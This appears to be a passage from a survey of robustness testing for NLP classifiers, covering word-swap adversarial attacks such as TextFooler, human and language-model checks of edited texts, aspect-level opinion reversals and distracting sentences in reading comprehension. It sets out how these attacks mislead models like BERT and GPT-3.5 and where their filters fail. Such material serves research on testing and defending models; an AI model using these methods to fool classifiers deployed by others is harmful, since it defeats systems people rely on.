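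They also found that TextFooler tends to replace common words with rare ones. In the Yelp data, the words it removed had appeared a median of 4,240 times in the classifier's training texts, and the words it inserted had appeared a median of 19 times. A classifier has little chance to learn the meaning of a word that rarely appears in its training texts. This kind of failure is real, but it will be uncommon in reviews that people write in ordinary language.

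### Why the filters let bad swaps through

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined the filters one at a time and found faults in each.

A word can have several senses, and a synonym for one may not fit another. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" could replace it. WordNet also lists "urge", which is a synonym for a different sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in news items. Only about 20% used a synonym for the right sense, and about 75% used one for a different sense.

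Most of the candidates from programs that use word vectors or BERT aren't synonyms. Of the 30 nearest neighbours in the kind of vectors TextFooler uses, on average 0.22 were WordNet synonyms for the sense used in the text and 1.01 were synonyms for a different sense. About 27 weren't synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word. Although WordNet is a strict standard that misses some acceptable replacements, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask readers to rate these other words, the program's later filters still have many unsuitable candidates to remove.

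Those filters let through too many swaps that change the meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the Universal Sentence Encoder gave almost the same similarity scores as it did for synonyms. Even replacing words with random common ones left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, and many attacks require a score of only about 0.85 or lower. The kind of word vectors TextFooler uses separated antonyms from synonyms almost perfectly, but didn't separate the right sense of a word from the wrong one.

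The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues added also misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, the checker found fewer than one error per sentence. This helps explain why so many of the edits that survive the stricter rules swap one form of a word for another, such as "film" for "films". Different forms of one word have very similar vectors, so they pass the similarity limits, and the checker often misses the resulting mistake.

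The search makes weak filters more harmful because it selects whichever remaining candidate lowers the classifier's confidence the most. When the classifier works well, that will often be a word that changes the opinion expressed in the text. A few antonyms in a list of candidates can therefore produce many false successes.

### A changed meaning can leave the label alone

The evidence so far suggests that most swaps damage the meaning. But over-sensitivity depends on the label, and studies that asked readers about the label reached milder conclusions.

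In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) compared people with the programs. They asked 43 crowd workers to replace words in film reviews until a RoBERTa classifier gave the wrong answer, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers could see which words most influenced the classifier and how it responded to each attempt. The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler.

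Other readers then rated the sentiment of every edited review from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Among the reviews that had fooled the classifier, only 58% of those edited by people kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and between 82% and 86% for each of three other programs, including the genetic search. These figures leave out reviews with an average rating of exactly 3.

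The workers' successful edits moved the sentiment rating by 1.15 points on average, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler, even though people understand the reviews and TextFooler doesn't. TextFooler's word vectors exclude most antonyms, whereas workers were free to type them. TextFooler also sent the classifier hundreds of versions of a review, while the workers' successful edits that kept the sentiment took about 11 queries on average. With so few attempts, workers probably made stronger changes.

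The 58% is therefore better evidence about the workers' edits than about whether harmless failures exist. TextFooler fooled the classifier on nearly every review, and about nine in ten of those reviews kept their sentiment. By that standard, this RoBERTa model was over-sensitive on most of the reviews.

A bad swap can leave a review's correct label unchanged. In one review from the experiment, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest" in the phrase "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". The words are far from synonyms, and Hauser and colleagues' readers would surely have rejected the swap. Yet readers who saw the whole altered review gave it an average sentiment of 1.0, the most negative rating possible, because the rest of it was still scathing. The classifier wrongly labelled it positive.

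Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 readers and nine programs that attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film and business reviews. Readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of the edited reviews and 88.8% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the other 28.1% of edited reviews as having changed class for readers. But readers also disagreed with the official label on 11.2% of the originals, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

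The average also hides large differences between programs. Readers correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews, which was not significantly below the figure for the originals. They correctly labelled only 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, little better than guessing. Both programs use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, but a word can fit and still reverse the meaning, as "bad" does when it replaces "good" in "the food was good".

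The five studies that checked TextFooler with readers can now stand side by side:

| | What readers saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Single sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative | 92% had the same label as the original |
| Mozes and colleagues | Film reviews | Sentiment, from 1 to 5 | 93% kept their sentiment |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film and business reviews | Positive or negative | 85.9% correct, against 88.8% for all originals |
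| Morris and colleagues | Original and edited reviews together | Whether the meaning stayed the same, from 1 to 5 | 3.28 on average |
| Hauser and colleagues | One swap in a short fragment | Whether the meaning stayed the same, from 1 to 7 | 24% of swaps scored above 5 |

The results disagree mainly because readers were asked different questions. Readers mostly approved of TextFooler's edits when judging the label, but not when judging the meaning. The amount of text also matters. Hauser and colleagues highlighted each change because they expect readers to overlook a few changed words in two long documents. The wording of the instructions can alter the answers too. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence, so the team had to add a note explaining the question.

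The studies' different thresholds also widen the gap. Morris and colleagues required an average rating of "agree". Hauser and colleagues accepted "somewhat agree" but required it for every swap, and a label check requires only a majority or a matching answer. TextFooler's limit on word similarity is also unclear, since Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7 while both later teams report 0.5.

The label studies are the relevant ones for over-sensitivity as the formulas define it. They suggest that most of TextFooler's successes against sentiment classifiers are real errors, but that many successes of programs that get suggestions from a language model are not. The meaning studies matter more for tasks where small changes in meaning can change the answer, such as natural language inference. Jin and colleagues found a sign of this when the agreement between readers' labels fell from 92% on film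 reviews to 85% on inference.

Fewer examples also pass when more annotators must agree. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods, some of which changed spelling or whole sentences, to a standard set of language tasks. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. The other 90% include texts that divided the annotators, so this figure does not show how many labels changed. The models the team tested did badly on a benchmark built from the examples that passed. ELECTRA's average score, for example, fell from 93.2 on the ordinary tasks to 41.7. That drop does not measure typical performance, because the team deliberately kept examples that fooled several models.

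### Newer attacks and odd-looking text

*LBA* (2026) describes a word-swap attack on sentiment classifiers that needs few queries and uses only the classifier's answer, not its probabilities. Ten volunteers labelled film reviews edited by five attacks in tests on BERT, with 50 originals from each of two datasets. Their labels were most accurate for the new attack's reviews. Like the earlier label checks, this supports the claim that the reviews kept their sentiment but doesn't show whether they kept their meaning.

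*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) returns to genetic search. Its program picks words at random and uses word vectors to keep replacements close in meaning. The program lowered the accuracy of several pre-trained models more than competing attacks did. But as Morris and colleagues showed with TextFooler, a larger drop in accuracy reflects a better search only if all the attacks follow equally strict rules about replacements.

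Old problems with words suggested by language models have persisted. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), a team tested its BeamAttack program on systems that detect misinformation. Automatic measures had favoured the program, but human judges found that only 7% of the sampled edits preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample contained only fact-checking texts, and nearly all of the edits targeted a RoBERTa model that had already been trained on attacks. The team blamed the changed meanings on words suggested by a language model, including antonyms, and suspected that deleted words had caused much of the nonsense.

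If word swaps turn a text into nonsense, it has no true label, so a model can't be wrong about it. Swaps that only make the text odd are a lesser problem. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers identified 60.3% of edited reviews as computer-altered and picked out about half of the changed words. A spammer may need edits that readers don't notice, since a suspicious reader won't be fooled even if the filter is. But a review can look odd and still be clearly negative, and a model that calls it positive has made an error.

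A replaced word is easier to miss in a long technical document than in a short film review. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of language models that review scientific papers, asked people to find the altered paragraph in a paper. Synonym swaps were hard to locate even when readers knew the text had been altered.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Human checks are slow, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether an edit preserved the meaning. *LBA* cites recent evidence that the judgements of OpenAI's GPT-4o agree well with people's. A November 2026 study suggests that this agreement depends heavily on the question and the model.

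*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) studies concept probes, which are simple formulas that predict a trait such as sentiment from a language model's internal activity. To test them, Klein needed edits that changed one trait but not another, and neutral synonym swaps for comparison. Two language models, one from the Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, checked which traits each edit had changed, whether it had made the text less fluent, and whether it had altered anything else in the meaning.

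On 158 synonym swaps in restaurant reviews, the Qwen judge accepted 46% and gpt-oss-120b accepted 92%. They reached the same verdict on only about half of the swaps. Two judges with these acceptance rates who decided at random would agree on about 47%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for such lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score here was 0.07. For synonym swaps in the other texts, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.39, and the highest score for any kind of edit was 0.55.

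Most of this disagreement was about style. The Qwen judge rated 51% of the swaps in restaurant reviews as making the text less fluent, while gpt-oss-120b rated only 8% that way. The judges were much closer on whether the swaps preserved the opinion that Klein wanted to hold constant, at 91% for Qwen and 100% for gpt-oss-120b. A researcher who combined all the ratings into one verdict of "valid" or "invalid" would get very different attack success rates from the two judges, even though they seldom disagreed about the label.

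Klein also compared the judges with people on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews. Crowd workers had made the edits, and five others had labelled the opinions. When asked whether an opinion was the same in both versions, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of workers 92% of the time, about as often as a single worker agreed with the other four. The Qwen judge agreed 77% to 84% of the time, and its disagreements were mostly changes it reported that the workers hadn't seen.

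Klein also planted errors in edits to Amazon reviews that both judges had accepted. When the planted error reversed an opinion, both judges accepted at most 8% of the edits. When it only made the opinion stronger or weaker, gpt-oss-120b accepted 58% to 68% of them, and the Qwen judge accepted 18%. A language model can therefore be useful for checking whether a swap has reversed a review's sentiment, but it is less dependable for checking whether the meaning is unchanged, which is the stricter question Morris and colleagues asked.

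### What a successful search proves

A single confirmed example is enough to prove that a classifier is over-sensitive. No survey is needed to establish that "horrific acting" is as negative as "terrible acting", so a classifier that treats them as opposites has made a mistake. A worst-case search is good at finding such cases because it can try hundreds of versions that a human tester would never think to write.

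An attack's success rate does not measure how often ordinary edits cause errors, as one of Jin and colleagues' own experiments shows. They switched off the ranking step and chose the words to replace at random, while keeping the same share of replaced words and the same method of choosing replacements. BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, so most of the damage came from choosing which words to replace. Everyday edits would probably do less harm than even the random version, since the program was still choosing replacements that would mislead BERT.

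In the second, they took IMDB reviews edited to fool BERT and gave them to two other classifiers, one of them an LSTM. BERT was wrong on all of the reviews by design, but the LSTM was right on 85.1% and the other on 84.1%, only about five percentage points below their usual accuracy. The search had found weaknesses peculiar to BERT rather than reviews that were especially hard to classify, so an attacker who wanted to fool a different classifier would mostly have to search again.

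A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it can miss word swaps that would fool the model. Under Morris and colleagues' stricter rules, TextFooler's search method fooled BERT on 10.6% of film-review sentences and the genetic method on 12.0%, so TextFooler's method missed some swaps that would have worked. Neither method tries rephrasing a sentence or changing its word order.

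Like any test that counts only changed answers as errors, these searches also miss under-sensitivity. If BERT had still labelled the "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" review positive, the search would have counted that as a success for the model, although a careful reader might have called the review negative.

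## Reviews in which one opinion is reversed

A reviewer can like a restaurant's burgers and dislike its fries. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model receives a review and a target, which is one of the things ("aspects") the review mentions. The model must classify the writer's opinion of the target as positive, negative or neutral. For "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" with "burgers" as the target, the correct answer is positive.

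This task can test for both errors on the same sentence. Changing "Tasty" to "Terrible" makes the correct answer for the burgers negative, so a model that still answers "positive" is under-sensitive. Changing "crispy" to "soggy" leaves the correct answer for the burgers positive, so a model that switches to "negative" is over-sensitive. Both edits replace an opinion word with its opposite, so a model that always reacts to such changes, or always ignores them, will fail one of the tests. To pass both, it has to work out which word describes the burgers.

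### Why ordinary test reviews hide both errors

Most research on this task has used laptop and restaurant reviews from SemEval 2014, a competition for language-processing systems. Each test item is a sentence with one target aspect. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* that in 83.9% of the laptop items and 79.6% of the restaurant items, no other aspect has a different sentiment from the target. A model can get these items right by judging the overall sentiment of the sentence, without identifying the writer's opinion of the target.

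To test how well this shortcut works, they trained a BERT model without giving it the target. It was right on 80.6% of the restaurant items, only 2.4 percentage points below the 83.0% of an ordinary BERT model that was given the target.

The shortcut fails when the opinions in a sentence differ. On the 122 restaurant items where the target's sentiment differed from that of every other aspect, the best of nine models got 63.9% right, compared with 86.7% on all restaurant items. On the 59 laptop items of this kind, it got 59.3% right, compared with 78.5% on all laptop items. These items were too few for a detailed analysis, so Xing and colleagues wrote a program to produce more and called the result the Aspect Robustness Test Set.

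### Three edits to one sentence

The program edits each sentence in up to three ways. With "burgers" as the target, they look like this:

| Edit | Sentence | Correct answer | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries." | Positive | |
| Reverse the opinion of the target | "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries." | Negative | Under-sensitivity |
| Reverse the other opinions | "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries." | Positive | Over-sensitivity |
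| Add opposite opinions | "Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!" | Positive | Over-sensitivity |

To reverse an opinion, the program takes the words that earlier researchers marked as expressing the opinion of each aspect and looks up their antonyms in WordNet. It drops any antonym that is a different part of speech from the original word, gives priority to words already in the vocabulary, and picks one at random if several remain. This turns "It's light and easy to transport" into "It's heavy and difficult to transport".

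If an opinion word has no suitable antonym, the program puts "not" before it if it is an adjective or a verb, and otherwise negates the nearest verb. For example, "The menu changes seasonally" becomes "The menu does not change seasonally". Finally, the program adjusts the conjunctions, so "The food is good, and the decor is nasty" becomes "The food is good, but the decor is nasty".

The program uses the same method to reverse the other opinions in a sentence. If one is already the opposite of the opinion about the target, the program strengthens it with an adverb instead. With "food" as the target, "It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor" becomes "It has great food but an unreasonable price, and the service is extremely poor", so only the food is still praised.

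To add opinions, the program collects phrases such as "service is severely slow" from the whole dataset and appends one to three of them to the sentence. It chooses phrases about aspects that the sentence doesn't mention, with sentiments that differ from the target's. This edit is much larger than a word swap, but it doesn't change the opinion about the target.

The finished set has 1,877 laptop items and 3,530 restaurant items, including the originals. The program could add opinions to every sentence but could reverse an opinion only where it found suitable words. Judging by the published totals and accuracies, the target opinion is reversed in 466 laptop items and 846 restaurant items, but the other opinions are reversed in only 135 and 444. The results for those 135 laptop items are therefore the least precise.

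### How people checked the sentences

Two native speakers judged whether each sentence was fluent and whether each aspect had the intended sentiment. They accepted about 92% of the items as fluent and 94% to 95% as having the right sentiments. They then repaired the rejected sentences with as few changes as possible.

These acceptance rates slightly overstate how well the program did, because the totals include the original sentences. If only edited sentences were repaired, 11% to 12% of them needed a repair for fluency and 7% to 9% for sentiment. In one typical mistake, the program changed a laptop's "light" weight to "dark". Without the human check, models would have been marked wrong for sensible predictions on such items.

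The program also couldn't reverse opinions that depend on common sense, such as "a 2-hour wait". The set therefore provides little evidence of how models handle implied complaints and praise.

### How nine models did

Xing and colleagues tested five older networks and four models based on BERT. They reported accuracy for each type of edit, along with the Aspect Robustness Score, which is the paired accuracy over each original sentence and its edited versions.

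The table shows the results for restaurant reviews, as percentages. For the two types of reversal, the figure before the arrow is the accuracy on the original versions of the same sentences. BERT-Sent is the model that isn't given the target, and BERT-PT is a BERT model with extra training on other reviews.

| Model | All originals | Target reversed | Others reversed | Opinions added | Aspect Robustness Score |
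|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 75.2 | 80.7 → 27.5 | 84.5 → 73.6 | 60.7 | 21.5 |
| GatedCNN | 77.0 | 85.1 → 23.2 | 88.1 → 73.0 | 54.9 | 13.1 |
| AttLSTM | 76.0 | 83.0 → 29.0 | 86.3 → 61.3 | 52.3 | 14.6 |
| TD-LSTM | 78.1 | 85.3 → 35.0 | 88.5 → 75.7 | 70.2 | 30.2 |
| GCN | 77.9 | 86.8 → 35.6 | 88.5 → 79.5 | 65.0 | 24.7 |
| BERT-Sent | 80.6 | 89.6 → 44.8 | 89.9 → 57.2 | 30.9 | 10.9 |
| CapsBERT | 83.5 | 89.5 → 71.9 | 91.0 → 74.5 | 77.9 | 55.4 |
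| BERT | 83.0 | 90.1 → 63.0 | 91.4 → 83.3 | 79.2 | 54.8 |
| BERT-PT | 86.7 | 92.2 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 81.8 | 80.3 | 59.3 |

Reversing the opinion of the target lowered average accuracy the most, by 42 percentage points, compared with about 16 for each of the other edits. On laptop reviews, accuracy fell by 34 points when the opinion of the target was reversed, 17 when the other opinions were reversed and 18 when opinions were added. The five older networks got only 23% to 36% of the reversed restaurant targets right, about the same as guessing at random among three labels. Under-sensitivity was therefore the larger problem for most of these models.

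BERT-Sent did badly after every edit, as expected of a model that uses only a review's overall sentiment. On laptop reviews, CapsBERT fell from 88.9% to 49.6% when the other opinions were reversed, almost as far as BERT-Sent, so it probably made little use of the target. Xing and colleagues note that CapsBERT's designers had built part of it specifically for restaurant reviews.

The laptop results also show that a model can be better overall but worse on one of the two errors. BERT-PT had a slightly higher Aspect Robustness Score than BERT (53.3% to 50.9%). It did much better when the other opinions were reversed (83.7% to 71.9%) but worse when the target was reversed (60.1% to 65.0%).

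The test was harder when the program combined two edits, reversing the other opinions in restaurant reviews and adding new ones. BERT-PT's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 78.6%. BERT-Sent's fell from 89.9% to 11.9%, because nearly everything in the sentence now pointed to the wrong answer.

Xing and colleagues report a drop in accuracy of up to 69.7 percentage points, but this figure compares ordinary accuracy on the original sentences with the Aspect Robustness Score. That score is all-or-nothing, so it is lower even for a model that handles edited sentences as well as the originals. On restaurant reviews, BERT-PT's score was 27 points below its accuracy on the originals, but its ordinary accuracy on the edited sentences was about 78%, a drop of 9 points.

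### Newer models on the same edits

A stronger model removed much of the over-sensitivity but left most of the under-sensitivity. *Towards Robust Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis through Non-counterfactual Augmentations* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested a large version of RoBERTa on Xing and colleagues' set. Adding opposite opinions to restaurant reviews no longer lowered accuracy, which was 86.7% before and 87.5% after. But reversing the opinion about the target lowered accuracy on restaurant reviews from 92.8% to 64.0%, about as low as BERT's, and on laptop reviews from 84.2% to 61.5%.

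The set remains difficult for fine-tuned models. *GHI* (2026) reports an ordinary accuracy of 75.0% on the restaurant set and 67.7% on the laptop set for DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Liu and colleagues had reached 81.3% and 77.3% with RoBERTa, the older model, so newer models aren't always better, although differences in size and training may explain the gap.

For large language models, the most detailed results are now old. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with the same three types of edit. They took the edits from *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit that automatically alters test data for many language tasks. The table compares accuracy on restaurant reviews before and after each edit:

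| Model | Target reversed | Others reversed | Opinions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, as tested in *TextFlint* | 90.3 → 62.6 | 91.4 → 57.0 | 90.3 → 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples in the prompt | 89.4 → 54.6 | 91.6 → 47.9 | 89.5 → 55.3 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples in the prompt | 92.5 → 70.7 | 93.0 → 71.0 | 92.6 → 89.5 |

Three worked examples in the prompt made GPT-3.5 much better at ignoring added opinions, but it still got about 30% of the reversals wrong. Without examples, its accuracy after opinions were added varied widely with the choice of prompt, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across three prompts.

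These figures aren't directly comparable with Xing and colleagues'. When the other opinions were reversed, the BERT model scored 57.0% on *TextFlint*'s items, while Xing and colleagues' BERT model scored 83.3% on theirs. The two models differed somewhat, but a gap this large suggests that the toolkit's edits are harder or contain more mistakes. This may also partly explain GPT-3.5's apparent over-sensitivity.

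More recent results are less detailed. In *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025), Meta's LLaMA-3 scored 94.6 on the original restaurant reviews and 90.2 on altered ones, a much smaller drop than GPT-3.5's, with a prompting method designed to make it more robust. But the paper gives one score for all the alterations and describes them as preserving meaning, so the result is only weak evidence of whether LLaMA-3 detects a change in the opinion of the target.

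### Measuring the two errors separately

Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, measure both errors. They reverse the opinion about one target and then ask the model about every aspect in the sentence. Target Sensitivity is the percentage of cases in which the model changes its answer for the edited target. Non-target Stability measures how often it keeps its answers for the other aspects.

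For example, one edit changes "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" to "The battery drains quickly, but the screen is dull". A good model changes its answer for the battery but not for the screen.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Target Sensitivity | Non-target Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6% | 61.3% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa | 85.4% | 66.8% | 81.7% |
| T5 | 84.1% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
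| DeBERTa | 87.2% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

All four models had lower Target Sensitivity than Non-target Stability, by between 9 and 17 percentage points. Even the best model did not change its answer for more than a quarter of the reversed targets.

A model that reads only the overall mood of a sentence would produce this pattern. Suppose a review praises the food, the service and the decor, and an edit reverses only the opinion of the food. A model that goes by the majority will still answer "positive" for all three. It will be wrong about the food, but its answers for the service and the decor will not change. High Non-target Stability therefore doesn't prove that a model connects each opinion with the right aspect. Xing and colleagues' second edit is a stricter test of this, because it reverses the other opinions and asks again about the target.

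Rafiuddin and colleagues don't state how many pairs of sentences they used, so there is no way to calculate margins of error for these percentages. They also report no human labelling of the test pairs. Instead, their program writes and checks the edits in several steps:

1. It finds the words that express the opinion of the target, using their distance from the target and their grammatical connection to it.
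2. It rewrites only those words or the clause around them. This allows changes that no antonym could make, such as "lasts all day" to "drains quickly".
3. It repairs the grammar without changing other aspects, names or numbers.
4. It converts both versions into graphs of their meaning and checks that the parts unrelated to the target still match.
5. It applies six further checks. A sentiment classifier must find that the opinion of the target has reversed and that the other opinions have stayed the same. The new sentence must also be close to the original in meaning, differ from it in few words, read fluently and contain no contradiction.

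The program kept 68.9% of the edits it generated. It rejected edits like "The trackpad is poor and smooth", made from "The trackpad is nice and smooth", because the new sentence both criticises and praises the trackpad. It also rejected edits like "It is a bad laptop and has a good display", made from a sentence that called the laptop easy to use. This edit criticises the laptop but doesn't say it is hard to use.

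Such checks are necessary. When Rafiuddin and colleagues only replaced opinion words with opposites from a word list, 46.7% of the edits that passed the automatic filter still contained mixed or contradictory opinions, compared with 4.6% when they used the full program.

### When a classifier checks the test

Using a sentiment classifier to check test items for other sentiment classifiers is circular, because the check works well only if the classifier can already do what the test is supposed to measure.

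The main danger of checking the edits with a classifier is that this discards the hardest items. Suppose a tester correctly reverses the target opinion in 100 sentences, and the model under test misses 30 of the reversals. The classifier misses 25, including 20 of the same 30, and the tester discards those 25. The model now fails on only 10 of the remaining 75 sentences, so its error rate appears to be 13% instead of 30%. The effect is stronger when the two models are more similar.

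Conversely, if the classifier accepts an edit that didn't reverse the opinion, a model that correctly keeps its answer gets a lower Target Sensitivity than it should. By Rafiuddin and colleagues' own automatic measure, the reversal worked in 92.4% of the edits they kept, so up to 7.6% may have this fault.

That is not enough to explain why Target Sensitivity was always lower. If every model had correctly kept its answer on all the faulty edits, T5's Target Sensitivity on the sound edits would be 70.5 ÷ 0.924, or 76.3%, still below its Non-target Stability of 79.2%. The gap would remain larger for the other three models. This calculation assumes that the 92.4% figure is right, and that figure also comes from a classifier.

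Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa model provides better support, from the set that people checked. It was right on 64.0% of restaurant items where the opinion about the target was reversed and 84.8% of those where the other opinions were reversed. The two studies used different edits and measures, but in both, models were worse at responding to a change in the opinion about the target than at keeping their answer when other opinions changed. The direction of the difference is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages in Rafiuddin and colleagues' table.

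### Reversing a whole review

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people reverse the sentiment of entire film reviews with as few changes as possible. A person can reverse an implied opinion, which Xing and colleagues' program could not do. The rewritten reviews were later also used for training, but as test data they measure under-sensitivity.

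Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets include film reviews edited to reverse the overall opinion. Their BERT model lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy on these reviews, whereas BERT lost 27 when Xing and colleagues reversed the opinion about one target in a restaurant review. One likely reason for the difference is that reversing a whole review changes most of its opinions in the same direction, which a model that relies only on overall sentiment can still detect. When only one opinion changes, the others still point to the old answer.

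The two kinds of test complement each other. A film review has only one label, so reversing the review can't show whether a model matches each opinion to the right thing. But a whole review is closer to the text many sentiment classifiers are used on.

### Reversed messages from Nairobi

Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, reversed the sentiment of informal WhatsApp messages from health groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi. The young people mixed English, Swahili and Sheng, a local slang. For each of 1,547 positive or negative messages, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote three reversed versions and chose the best one. In a simple case, "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") became "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea").

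Seven models labelled the messages. Ochieng and colleagues scored each model by multiplying its F1, an accuracy-like measure from 0 to 1, by the share of messages to which it gave a valid label. By this score, several models seemed to do far worse when the sentiment was reversed. The last column below divides the score by that share, to show how well each model did on the messages it labelled.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Share labelled after | F1 on labelled messages after |
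|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.96 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.97 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 99.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.94 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 47.4% | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.78 | 0.35 | 37.6% | 0.93 |

Ochieng and colleagues attribute the drops to both wrong labels and missing ones. For the four models at the bottom of the table, however, missing labels account for nearly all of the drop. When these models did answer, they usually gave the correct new label, so their results are not evidence of under-sensitivity. Three of them also left almost exactly the same share of messages unlabelled, which suggests a technical cause. Only Phi-4 labelled nearly everything and still did clearly worse after the reversal.

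The high scores of the GPT-4 models are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 wrote and selected the messages. Six people rated a sample of 50 reversed messages and found the change of sentiment clear in 79% of their ratings on average. When GPT-4 models acted as judges, the figure was 98%. The GPT-4 models may therefore have scored so well partly because they share GPT-4's criteria for positive and negative messages.

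The edits weren't always small, either. When GPT-4 made a message negative, it often exaggerated the tone, and it sometimes translated mixed-language messages or rewrote them in standard Swahili. A harsh message in standard language is probably easier to classify than a mild complaint in slang, so the test may have been easier than it looks.

### A very low score for negation

One test of negation seems to have found extreme under-sensitivity. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) tested a DistilBERT classifier on about 200 short reviews. Like CheckList, metamorphic testing compares a model's outputs before and after an edit. The classifier kept its answer for 100% of the reviews when a program replaced words with synonyms, 98.5% when it added typing errors and 96.5% when it changed the word order. When the program added a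 negation, which should have reversed the answer, the classifier changed its answer only 28.5% of the time.

Taken at face value, these results give an over-sensitivity rate of 0% for synonyms and an under-sensitivity rate of 71.5% for negation. But the negations were added with simple templates, and some of the resulting sentences have no clear sentiment. One begins "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable". Another example, "The movie was not good and entertaining", doesn't make clear whether the film was entertaining. Karanam and Bhargav don't report asking people to label the edited reviews, so we don't know how often the correct answer had changed.

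Their examples of failures add to the doubt. In both failed negations they list, the classifier changes its answer from negative to positive, which counts as a success under their own rule for negations.

The perfect score for synonyms may also be less impressive than it seems, because the program replaced only words on a fixed list and would have left reviews without those words unchanged. The classifier may well have trouble with negation, but 71.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often it fails.

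### Asking people for the new label

A more careful procedure is to have a language model write the edits and people decide the correct answers afterwards. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 types of edit, including negation, synonyms and added opinion words. Four people checked each item for sentiment analysis and three other classification tasks. They first rejected edits that were not fluent or didn't make the intended change. They then labelled the edited text without seeing the original label, and the researchers dropped any text whose sentiment was neutral or unclear. About 100 items remained for each type of edit.

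GPT-4o produced edits and was also one of the models they tested, so some circularity remained. To check for it, they compared how well GPT-4o produced each type of edit with how well it handled that type when tested, and found no clear relationship. Because people supplied the labels, GPT-4o also couldn't raise its score just by agreeing with its own judgement of a text, as the GPT-4 models could in the Nairobi test.

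In sentiment analysis, large language models were more robust overall than older fine-tuned models such as BERT. The reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, also did better overall than large models not trained to reason. However, the score used in these comparisons counts every item on which a model is right about one version and wrong about the other, whether or not the correct label changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from ignoring harmless edits and how much from noticing reversed opinions.

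## Reading comprehension and inference when the meaning changes

Reversing the sentiment of a film review makes the opposite label correct, but in reading comprehension an edit can either change the correct answer or leave the question without one. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses a passage in which the Broncos practise for the Super Bowl at Stanford University and the Panthers at San Jose State. A model asked where the Broncos practised should answer Stanford. Changing "Broncos" to "Panthers" in the question makes San Jose State the correct answer. If "Broncos" is changed to "Cowboys", the passage no longer contains an answer, and the model should abstain and say it can't tell.

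Repeating "Stanford" is wrong in both cases. But the second case is a fair test only for a model that can abstain, and several of the best-known experiments used models that could not.

### A sentence that resembles an answer

The distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to passages left the true answer unchanged. Their main program, AddSent, makes each sentence by changing the meaning of the question:

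1. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
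4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

The program then tries the approved sentences on the model and keeps the one that does the most damage.

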